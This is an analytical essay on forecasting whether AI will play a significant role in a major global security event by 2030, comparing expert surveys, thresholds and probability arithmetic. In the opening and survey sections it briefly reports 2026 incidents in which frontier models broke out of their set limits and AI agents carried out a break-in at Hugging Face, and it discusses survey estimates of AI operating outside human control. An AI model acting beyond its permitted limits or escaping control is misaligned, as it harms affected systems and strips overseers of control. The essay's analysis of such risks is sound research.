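# Will AI play a significant role in a major global security event by 2030? Expert views and the forecasting problem

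## What would count as AI playing a significant role

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as reading images, writing code or planning. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence and select targets. Criminals use it for fraud and hacking, and security teams use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The most capable general-purpose systems at any given time are called frontier models. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents from July and August 2026 in which such models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems.

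Research institutes and forecasting groups have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster on an international scale, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. Their estimates range from a fraction of 1% to well over half, and much of that range comes from how the question is worded. If AI only has to be present, the answer is already yes, because image-recognition software on one drone in one war would count. But the typical expert puts the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less. Any estimate therefore has to start by defining "major", "global security event", "significant role" and "by 2030".

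### The event, its size and the deadline

"International security" has competing definitions, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. They use the term broadly, to mean the efforts and conditions that keep peace and stability among states. By that definition, a global security event is a war, attack, crisis or breakdown whose effects cross borders and draw a response from several governments. A software fault that disables payment systems across a continent would count if several governments suspected a rival of causing it, but one that grounds aircraft in a single country would not, however much it costs.

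"Major" needs a threshold, and recent surveys have used very different ones. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey. That round used two thresholds many orders of magnitude apart. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 security practitioners and experts, most of them current or former US officials, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

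| Source | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP "harm event" | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues, MIT Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Institute for Security and Technology | More than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 |
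| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

The thresholds run from 50 deaths to more than 800 million. An event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people, so for the same deadline and the same role for AI, the higher threshold can't be more likely to be met than the lower one. But readers can't tell from a forecast for 50 deaths how much less likely the larger toll is. Its probability might be half as high or a thousandth as high, depending on how often forecasters think small disasters grow into large ones.

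A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would pass LEAP's lower threshold and count as catastrophic in the MIT study, but it would not count in the Institute for Security and Technology's question. LEAP's lower threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the MIT study's threshold is 1 million deaths or the same $100 billion. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a prediction market (a site where people bet on outcomes), counts each death as $10 million in losses. At that rough exchange rate, 50 deaths equal $500 million and 1 million deaths equal $10 trillion, so LEAP's threshold is much easier to reach through deaths and the MIT study's through financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that some experts may have focused on whichever type was easiest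 to quantify.

"Civilisation-scale intangible harm" is even looser. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples, so two experts could both answer 15% while thinking of entirely different disasters.

None of these thresholds directly measures security. A transport accident with 50 deaths could meet LEAP's lower threshold without affecting international security, and the 24 risks in the MIT study include environmental harm and inequality. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 caused a single combat death and would meet none of the numerical thresholds in the table, yet it brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

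"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. As of December 2026, that is the difference between three years and four. The sensible reading is the end of 2030, and the event should have to begin by then, even if investigators establish AI's part in it later. Forecasts for more distant deadlines are hard to convert to this one. If someone gives a 30% chance by the end of 2050, and the risk is the same every year, the chance over the first four of those 24 years is 1 − 0.7^(4/24), or about 6%. But few people who study AI expect the yearly risk to stay level, and the answer for 2030 depends on whether they think it will rise steadily, jump early, or peak and then decline as defences improve.

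### Roles AI could have

AI plays a significant role when it changes whether an event happens, how large it grows or how it ends. AI could be involved in a crisis in at least six ways, and not all of them meet that standard.

- It could start the event. A warning system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and a commander fires, or an AI agent breaks into a foreign network that nobody told it to attack.
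- It could be the decisive means. People choose to attack, and AI gives them an ability they would otherwise have lacked, as when a group without trained biologists gets working instructions for a pathogen.
- It could add speed or scale. The attackers could have done the same thing by hand, but to ten targets and not ten thousand, or over weeks that would have left diplomats time to talk.
- It could be present and make no difference. During the 2026 war with Iran the state-linked *Tehran Times* posted an AI-made picture of a wrecked US radar site. As DW's *Fact check* (2026) established, Iran really had attacked the base in the picture, and the attack did not depend on the fake.
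- It could be the thing states quarrel over. Pruet and colleagues ask whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power, and they connect the answer to arms races and pre-emptive action. A blockade to cut off a rival's supply of AI chips would be a crisis about AI, even if no AI system did anything in it.
- It could help to prevent or contain a crisis, by spotting an intrusion early, for example, or by helping negotiators find terms. Pruet and colleagues list better diplomacy among the possibilities.

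Under the last of these, AI that shortens a war has played a significant role because it changed how the war ended, but AI that prevents a war leaves no event to count. Any tally of AI's part in security events will therefore miss its largest successes, and a forecast of harm is not a forecast of AI's net effect on security.

Forecasting questions and incident databases differ in which roles for AI they count. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers malfunctions, so it leaves out an AI weapon that does exactly what its owners intended. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is more permissive and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". That rule suits a catalogue that aims to miss nothing, but a count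 of such incidents is a poor measure of how often AI mattered. One set of coding rules for the AI Incident Database is more useful here, because annotators judge separately whether harm occurred, whether the incident involved an AI system, and whether they can directly and clearly link the two. In many arguments about AI and security, people show that an AI system was involved and treat that as evidence of a direct link to the harm.

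### The counterfactual test

One way to tell whether AI played a significant role in an event, and was not just involved, is to ask whether the event would have happened, or grown as large, without it. The prediction-market question above uses a version of this test and excludes any incident that would have happened without AI's involvement.

Three episodes from 2026 would not count, each for a different reason. AI agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so AI's role was significant. But the break-in was not a global security event, since the official responses that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues record came from US legislators and state attorneys general. The November technology outages disrupted far more people, but AI's role in them was too indirect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani,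 2026) reports no sign of a common cause or an attack, and links the outages to AI only through the rush to patch flaws that AI tools had found. The false satellite images of Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal, were not part of any security event, because journalists made them to try out a Google tool, as NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) explains.

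In harder cases, the answer will depend on what "without AI" means. It could mean that only the attackers lose AI, or that everyone does, which also removes the AI tools that found the flaw. Attackers without AI might have hired more people and carried out the attack a few months later. The fairest comparison is probably with what the same people would have done using the next-best tools they had, but this is a judgement, and careful analysts could disagree about it even with all the facts. They will often lack those facts, because attribution (establishing who carried out an attack and whether and how they used AI) can take months, and governments may keep the evidence secret.

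AI may also change the odds of a crisis without leaving evidence of its role in any particular one. Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 2% chance each year without AI and a 6% chance with it. If one then breaks out, the chance that it would not have happened without AI is (6 − 2)/6, or two in three, provided AI does not also prevent some crises of the same kind. It may be impossible to tell from investigating that crisis whether it would have happened without AI.

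*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which AI leads to a series of harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that make one another worse. The catastrophe might still occur if any one use of AI were removed, so judging one system at a time could lead us to conclude that none of them played a significant role. In such cases, the test has to apply to AI as a whole.

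Some of LEAP's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a route without AI is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks. If the first group is right, then by 2030 nearly every major crisis will involve AI, so its involvement alone will be uninformative. The counterfactual test would then be more important but also harder to apply, because there would be fewer crises without AI to compare against.

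### How forecasters state and score their answers

A forecast that anyone can check needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, but this did not count because the models had already been released. Forecasts can't be scored without such rules, though this result may seem pedantic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's proposed question *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) had only a link to a news article as its description. Forecasters and whoever judged the result would have had to guess what "cause" meant.

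Many forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often a type of event has happened in the past. If a type of crisis broke out in 3 of the last 60 years, its base rate is 5% a year, or about a 19% chance of at least one over four years. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. An overall forecast would also need to account for how likely slow and rapid progress are.

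Surveys then have to combine many answers into one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 14%. One extreme answer can change the mean a lot without changing the median. This matters when comparing the surveys in the table, because Saeri and colleagues report means for their risk probabilities, while LEAP's headline figures are medians. A median can also hide disagreement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

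A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds (three in the MIT study), letting them see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. Anonymity limits deference to well-known experts, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently. The panel can still converge on a mistake.

Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. LEAP puts the same questions to them and to AI experts, which allows a comparison between forecasting skill and subject knowledge. Their record is judged by calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% should happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event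 happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all of a person's forecasts. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

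## What security practitioners and foreign-policy specialists expect

Between November 2025 and July 2026, four institutions surveyed people who work on security or foreign policy. None asked how likely AI is to play a significant role in a global security event by 2030. The surveys mostly covered which threats worry respondents, or whether they think AI makes conflict more or less likely, but not by how much. The answers are therefore better evidence of how AI could contribute to a crisis than of how likely such a crisis is.

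### What US practitioners worry about

The Institute for Security and Technology ran the most detailed of the four surveys. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, who said her institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

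Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security. Adversarial misuse made the top three for 72% of them and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. But "adversarial misuse" covered both cyber and biological weapons, so the 72% figure doesn't distinguish respondents who expect cyberattacks from those who expect biological attacks. The rankings also combine how likely a threat is with how bad it would be, so a respondent could reasonably rank a 1% risk of an engineered pandemic above a near-certain wave of fraud.

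The most common worry about military uses of AI was that it would accelerate operational decisions beyond human command, which 62% put in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came next in the overall ranking. On a separate question about information operations, 60% chose influence campaigns that AI generates and adapts faster than anyone can counter them, and 55% chose AI-made intelligence products that sway policy decisions during a crisis. An influence campaign could reach millions of people without changing anything, but a fake intelligence report would clearly have a significant role if it changed what a government did in a crisis.

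Respondents were much less sure how AI would reshape conflict. The largest group (32%) said they were unsure, while 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15% expected no significant change.

They leaned further in one direction on relations between the United States and China. A majority, 54%, thought AI would increase the risk of escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict), while 7% thought AI would reduce that risk. Another 27% were uncertain, and most of the rest thought the effect would depend on factors such as how the two countries use AI and which is ahead. This is compatible with the uncertainty about war. Someone who thinks AI will raise the yearly chance of a US–China war from 0.5% to 1% would say it increases the risk but still expect peace in any given year.

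The researchers asked for a few probabilities, including the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, but the median was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this probably wouldn't happen. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili nevertheless said at the launch event that respondents are "very confident" it will.

Some of the spread may come from the wording. AI operating outside human control could mean an agent that escapes a test environment for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever shut down. On the loosest reading, it has already happened, in the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed six days after the survey closed. Most respondents don't seem to have equated losing control with disaster. While 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, only 26% gave a chance that high to an AI-caused catastrophe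 with more than 10 million deaths before 2050.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also highlight that 61% put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents, though the foreword calls them a majority of respondents. Many of the others declined to name an acceptable level.

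Respondents also expected large benefits. Asked which national security functions could gain most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities and 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning. Some wrote that the main opportunity was avoiding wars, and one observed that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". An AI system that gives leaders two extra days' notice of an attack could help them stop it, but the survey's nuclear specialists most feared that a false warning could start a war.

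### Cyber, nuclear and biological specialists

The survey's optional sections for people with relevant expertise received 42 responses on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons and 25 on chemical and biological weapons. In a group of 25, each person accounts for four percentage points. Even if the researchers had drawn those 25 at random from a large population, a result of 52% would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 25), or about 20 points either way. They recruited respondents through professional networks, so the real uncertainty is larger and harder to calculate.

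In the cyber group, 57% expected AI to tilt the offence-defence balance towards attackers, helping them more than defenders. Yet 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains in defence. These expectations are compatible if attackers gain more or gain sooner. The challenges respondents most often ranked in their top three were attacks that move faster than defenders can respond (70%) and a lower barrier to entry for less skilled attackers (68%). About half (52%) rated AI-assisted discovery and weaponisation of software flaws a critical risk.

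In their written comments, respondents mostly expected AI to exploit existing weaknesses on a larger scale, and few expected it to invent new kinds of attack. One considered water, rural power and municipal systems the highest-risk targets because their operators have few resources. By the counterfactual test, AI would have a significant role in an attack on those systems if hackers without it could have reached only a handful of them. No respondent was highly confident that people could rein in an AI system that had gone beyond its assigned task on a network, and 48% said it would depend entirely on implementation.

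Half of the nuclear group thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) outweigh the benefits, and only 21% were positive. NC3 comprises the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. When asked to rank the dangers, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings and recommendations in their top three. The same share included the risk that people short of time will trust a machine's output over their own judgement, known as automation bias.

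The outcome respondents dreaded was an accident. In their written answers, they described an AI-enabled false warning during a crisis, which leaders would have minutes to check and no independent way to verify. Some also worried that a weaker state, afraid of losing its arsenal in a first strike, would build an automated retaliation system that would malfunction.

Across the whole sample, 96% agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule would stop the automated retaliation system, but it would do little about the false warning, because a president who launches missiles in response to an AI system's mistake has still made the decision. A safeguard against false warnings would have to cover what the warning system is allowed to report and how people verify it.

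Of the 25 people who answered questions about chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favours offence and 12% thought it favours defence. More were very or extremely concerned about AI worsening the problem of biological research that can serve both medicine and weapons (64%) than about the chemical equivalent (41%). A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years.

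Those last two figures add up to 70%, and at least one expert has misread them. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying at the launch that 70% of respondents thought AI "already" increases the risk. The correct figure for "already" is 33%, or about eight people. Hopkins also said that she hears much less agreement about this from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This difference may exist because security specialists know more about who is trying to obtain such weapons, or because they know less about how hard the laboratory work is.

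Respondents also disagreed about whether the biological threat comes mainly from states or from small groups. Most accepted that AI can already help design pathogens, but many said the main obstacle is still producing and spreading them. If they are right, AI helps people with laboratories and trained staff more than it helps amateurs, and the danger by 2030 comes mainly from state programmes. Respondents who worried more about small groups thought AI was lowering the barriers for them faster than defences were improving. Neither side had to estimate the chance of an attack, and biological weapons could become much easier to develop without anyone using one in the next four years.

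### War, nuclear use and AI in the next decade

Foreign-policy specialists are willing to predict major wars, but the surveys mostly don't connect these wars to AI. For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, surveyed 447 people from its network between 14 November and 5 December 2025. *Welcome to 2036*, a summary of the results by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), reports that 22% expect someone to use nuclear weapons and 70% expect China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. More than 40% expect another world war, about the same as the 40% in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

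The same people were fairly optimistic about AI's effect on global affairs, with 56% expecting it to be positive on balance and 32% negative. Most (58%) expected AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities on any task by 2036. Felton reports in *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* that 73% also expected AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human in the process.

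These results don't show that specialists expect AI to matter in the next world war, because the questions about war and about AI were separate. If 41% expect a world war and 73% expect AI to make lethal decisions, as few as 14% might expect both (41 + 73 − 100), and those people might not think that AI would affect how the war starts or ends.

The 41% is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the specialists' estimate of the chance of a world war. If every respondent had thought the chance was 45%, they might all have answered no, and the share would have been zero. So it makes no sense to scale the figure down from ten years to four, as one could with a probability.

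Yes-or-no answers can also swing a lot from one year to the next, as when the share expecting no nuclear use jumped from 52% to 78%. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who comments on the results in Aylward and colleagues, suggests that people may have become less worried about Russia using such weapons in Ukraine. That would help explain why the share naming Russia fell from 26% to 15%. But the shares naming North Korea, terrorist groups and Israel all fell by more than half, and these have little to do with Ukraine. A different mix of respondents, or perhaps a general change of mood, seems at least as plausible an explanation.

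The panel's economic forecast also gives some reason to doubt its judgement. Unlike a forecast of war, it can be checked against growth rates. Most respondents (58%) expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on economics at the Atlantic Council, call this "very likely wrong" and calculate that China would overtake the United States in 2041 at 2025 growth rates.

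The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and think tank, asked more directly about AI and international order. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses from between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales, one for how many actors will be able to build frontier AI and one for how far countries will follow common rules on it. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the two scales produce four possible world orders:

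| | Two or three actors can build frontier AI | Dozens of actors can |
|---|---|---|
| Countries follow common rules | Regulated bipolarity | Inclusive governance |
| Countries follow competing rules | Contested hegemony | Fragmented multipolarity |

More than 80% of respondents placed the world nearer to competing rules. They split on who will build frontier AI, with 46% expecting a few actors and 54% expecting dozens, so at least 26% must have expected something like contested hegemony and at least 34% something like fragmented multipolarity. CFR also asked them to rank the four orders by stability, which it defined by the likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption. But people can agree on which order is most dangerous and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

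One item in the questionnaire describes a "serious AI-related accident or security incident with international repercussions", which is very close to an AI-related global security event. CFR asked respondents how much such an incident within three years would change their other estimates, but they did not have to say whether it would happen. More than 70% thought it would make the governance of AI more coherent, and more than 60% thought it would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands.

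In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal describe this as more than 70% of respondents calling a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". The questionnaire doesn't support that reading, because respondents rated each possible event separately and never compared how likely the events were. More than 70% also said that a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, and the two can hardly both be the most likely trigger.

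The answers suggest that the politics after an incident would matter a great deal. Most respondents expected an accident to bring countries' rules closer together, but 53% expected a US–China conflict to drive them apart. An AI failure might lead to an agreement if Washington and Beijing both recognised it as an accident, but could start such a conflict if either government took it for an attack. Respondents also thought that AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more likely by 2035, and Brandt and Segal mention rushed decisions and loss of control over autonomous systems among the reasons.

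IRSEM, a French military research institute, is the only one of the four to have asked about 2030. For *2030*, Hiliquin and Perchoc (2026) contacted 617 people from IRSEM's European research network and the French defence ministry, and 269 answered between 20 November 2025 and 6 January 2026. Of these, 70% rated cyber threats to infrastructure a high or critical risk, but only 37% said the same of "AI and disinformation", which the questionnaire treated as a single item. For conflict between states, the paper gives 42% in one place and 84% in another. Hiliquin and Perchoc do not explain the difference, but one figure may cover only a single category of answer, since the larger is exactly double the smaller.

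AI scored low in the closed question, but respondents mentioned it far more prominently when asked an open question about underestimated sources of instability that could become critical by 2030, where it came up more than any other threat. They wrote about drones, autonomous decision-making, infrastructure sabotage and deepfakes. Most of these didn't fit obviously into the closed question, which may explain AI's low score there. It's also possible that respondents considered AI only a moderate risk but thought other people rated it even lower.

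| Survey | Latest year covered | How it connected AI to crises or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 2050 for catastrophe; no date for most questions | Asked about US–China escalation, false nuclear warnings and fake intelligence in crises, mostly as rankings |
| CFR | 2035 | Asked whether military AI makes great-power conflict more likely, and what a serious AI incident would change |
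| Aylward and colleagues | 2036 | Asked about AI and about war separately |
| Hiliquin and Perchoc | 2030 | Rated AI and interstate conflict as separate risks; some open answers connected them |

### Who answered, and how well the questions worked

All four institutions recruited people through their own networks, so the results may not represent security specialists in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. About two-thirds of the people they invited did not complete the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. People who consider AI overhyped have less reason to spend that time, even for the money, and their absence would push the estimates of risk upwards. The three American surveys also drew on similar circles of current and former officials, think-tank staff and executives.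 Some people may have answered more than one, so agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks.

Most of the respondents were American. Everyone who responded to the Institute for Security and Technology was based in the United States, and 84% of CFR's respondents said they were based in North America. Just over half of the Atlantic Council's respondents were US citizens, while two were from Taiwan, one was from China, one was from Iran and none were from Russia. This imbalance matters more for crises than for most subjects, because escalation depends on how each government interprets the other's actions. A retired US general may know well how Washington would react to a false AI warning but can only guess at Beijing's reaction.

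Views also differed by age, at least among CFR respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected a few actors to control frontier AI, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The oldest group was also the largest, so the slim overall majority for wide diffusion partly reflects the age of CFR's membership. The survey doesn't show which age group is right. Older respondents may have seen more technologies spread, while younger ones may know more about the cost of training a frontier model.

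Funding is another reason for some caution. The Future of Life Institute supported the Institute for Security and Technology's survey as a partner and published the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported CFR's project. There is no sign that either funder influenced the answers, but a sponsor's interests can affect which questions a survey includes, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked a good deal about losing control of AI and about red lines.

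Tkeshelashvili and colleagues showed everyone the answer options in the same order, and they note that people may have favoured the ones near the top. That could matter for options with similar results, such as AI-run influence campaigns (60%) and fake intelligence products (55%), but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 54% and 7% on US–China escalation. Sixteen people also answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound measured.

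The probability answers have a more basic weakness. The researchers asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving, and for the years of a later transition to superintelligence. The three years have to come in that order, since an event can't have a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and only a 10% chance by 2035. Yet 17 of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, and the researchers kept only the middle year from their answers. Another two gave the years exactly backwards, which the researchers treated as mislabeling and corrected.

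Some of those 17 may have misread the form, but about one respondent in seven gave answers that cannot all be true. That error is easy to detect, whereas a single probability, such as the 33% for AI operating outside human control, cannot be checked this way. A person can type 75% to mean "I'm quite worried", and the number will look the same as a careful estimate. LEAP and the MIT study also rely on stated probabilities, but LEAP includes practised superforecasters and the MIT experts could revise their answers.

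The surveys are also older than their publication dates suggest. The Atlantic Council and IRSEM finished theirs before the 2026 war with Iran, and CFR and the Institute for Security and Technology finished theirs before the AI incidents of July and August became public. Respondents might now rate the risk of AI escaping human control higher. They might also be more confident that governments and companies can contain such an escape, since none of those incidents grew into an international crisis.

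## Panels that put probabilities on serious AI harm by 2030

Two large panels have estimated the chance of serious AI harm by around 2030. In the MIT study, specialists in AI risk gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks an average 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. LEAP's answers imply a 15% to 18% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2031. The figures are similar even though the MIT study's death threshold is 20,000 times higher than LEAP's and its 21% covers only one of 24 risks. If the two panels had been thinking of the same kinds of events, the MIT figure should be much lower.

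### How the MIT panel reached its figures

Saeri and colleagues recruited people from 37 countries who had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

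The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters. That category covers people using AI to write malware, develop weapons (including autonomous, biological and nuclear ones) or cause mass harm with them.

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep up their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

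| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive, hack or design weapons, whoever is at fault) | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
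| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the panel put the probability of 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. Even with mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

According to MIT's summary of the study, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. But the two frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite come from US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failing from its design and the record of similar dams. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

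The 95% intervals show how different the average might have been with another set of similar experts, not how close 21% is to the truth. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the actual answers and checking how much the average moved.

The interval shows how much the 84 raters disagreed. Its width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about (27.5 − 15.1) / 3.92 × √84, or 29 percentage points. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that some people gave very high figures and many more gave low ones. If three-quarters had said 4% and one-quarter 72%, the average would be 21%, with about the published interval, but the median would be 4%. The real answers were surely less polarised, but the typical expert probably still gave weapons and cyberattacks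 a probability well under 21%.

### Whether the 24 probabilities fit together

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one of the risks is to turn catastrophic, and they warn readers not to infer that this is highly likely. Calculating what their figures would imply is still useful because it tests how literally anyone can take them.

If the risks are independent, so that one catastrophe makes the others no more or less likely, and we assign exactly 10% to 18 risks and 5% to the other six, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 is 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 89%. Using the published figures instead for the five risks in the table raises it to 93%. Even the pragmatic-mitigations figures would imply about 80%.

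If the risks overlap completely, so that any catastrophe counted under a less likely risk also counts under the most likely one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the largest single figure, 21.5%. This is the minimum under any pattern of overlap, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of any particular one.

I doubt many of the experts meant anything like 89%, which would make a disaster on this scale within five years close to certain. Their views probably imply a figure much nearer the lower end, because the categories overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a company had released that system too early to beat a rival, and regulators had failed to stop it, the same attack could also count under competitive dynamics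 and governance failure.

A simple example shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI development goes badly wrong by 2030. If it does, each of the 18 larger risks has a one-in-three chance of becoming catastrophic and each of the six smaller ones has a one-in-six chance; otherwise, none does. Each larger risk then has a 10% chance overall and each smaller one 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 30%, because at least one is almost certain if development goes badly wrong.

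The published figures are therefore compatible with a probability anywhere from about one in five to near certainty. The averages also come from different groups of raters, so it may be that no single expert holds all 24 views. Adding the risks together would not give a valid probability, since even the minimum figures sum to 210%.

### LEAP's forecasts of harm

LEAP avoids this problem by asking one question about AI-driven harm of any kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts precise enough to check later. The experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys began in June 2025 and will continue through 2028, so the organisers can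 score some forecasts well before 2030.

In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. It's unusual for superforecasters to be more worried than experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, and they acknowledge that their own panel's estimates may be too high for this reason. But an event with 50 deaths in 24 years is not very extreme, since one bad failure in a power grid or a weapon system could kill that many people.

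The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming it happens at all. Under that assumption, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the 25% by each group's probability that the event happens at all (62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters) gives overall probabilities of 15.5% and 17.5% by 2031. If "by 2031" includes that year and the risk is the same each year, the figures for the end of 2030 are closer to 13% and 15%.

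Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three forecasters might give the event probabilities of 20%, 62% and 90%, and the early date probabilities of 10%, 25% and 60%. If the answers pair up in that order, the median of their combined forecasts is 15.5%. If the first two forecasters' answers on the early date are swapped, the median drops to about 6%. Other pairings can raise it above 20%.

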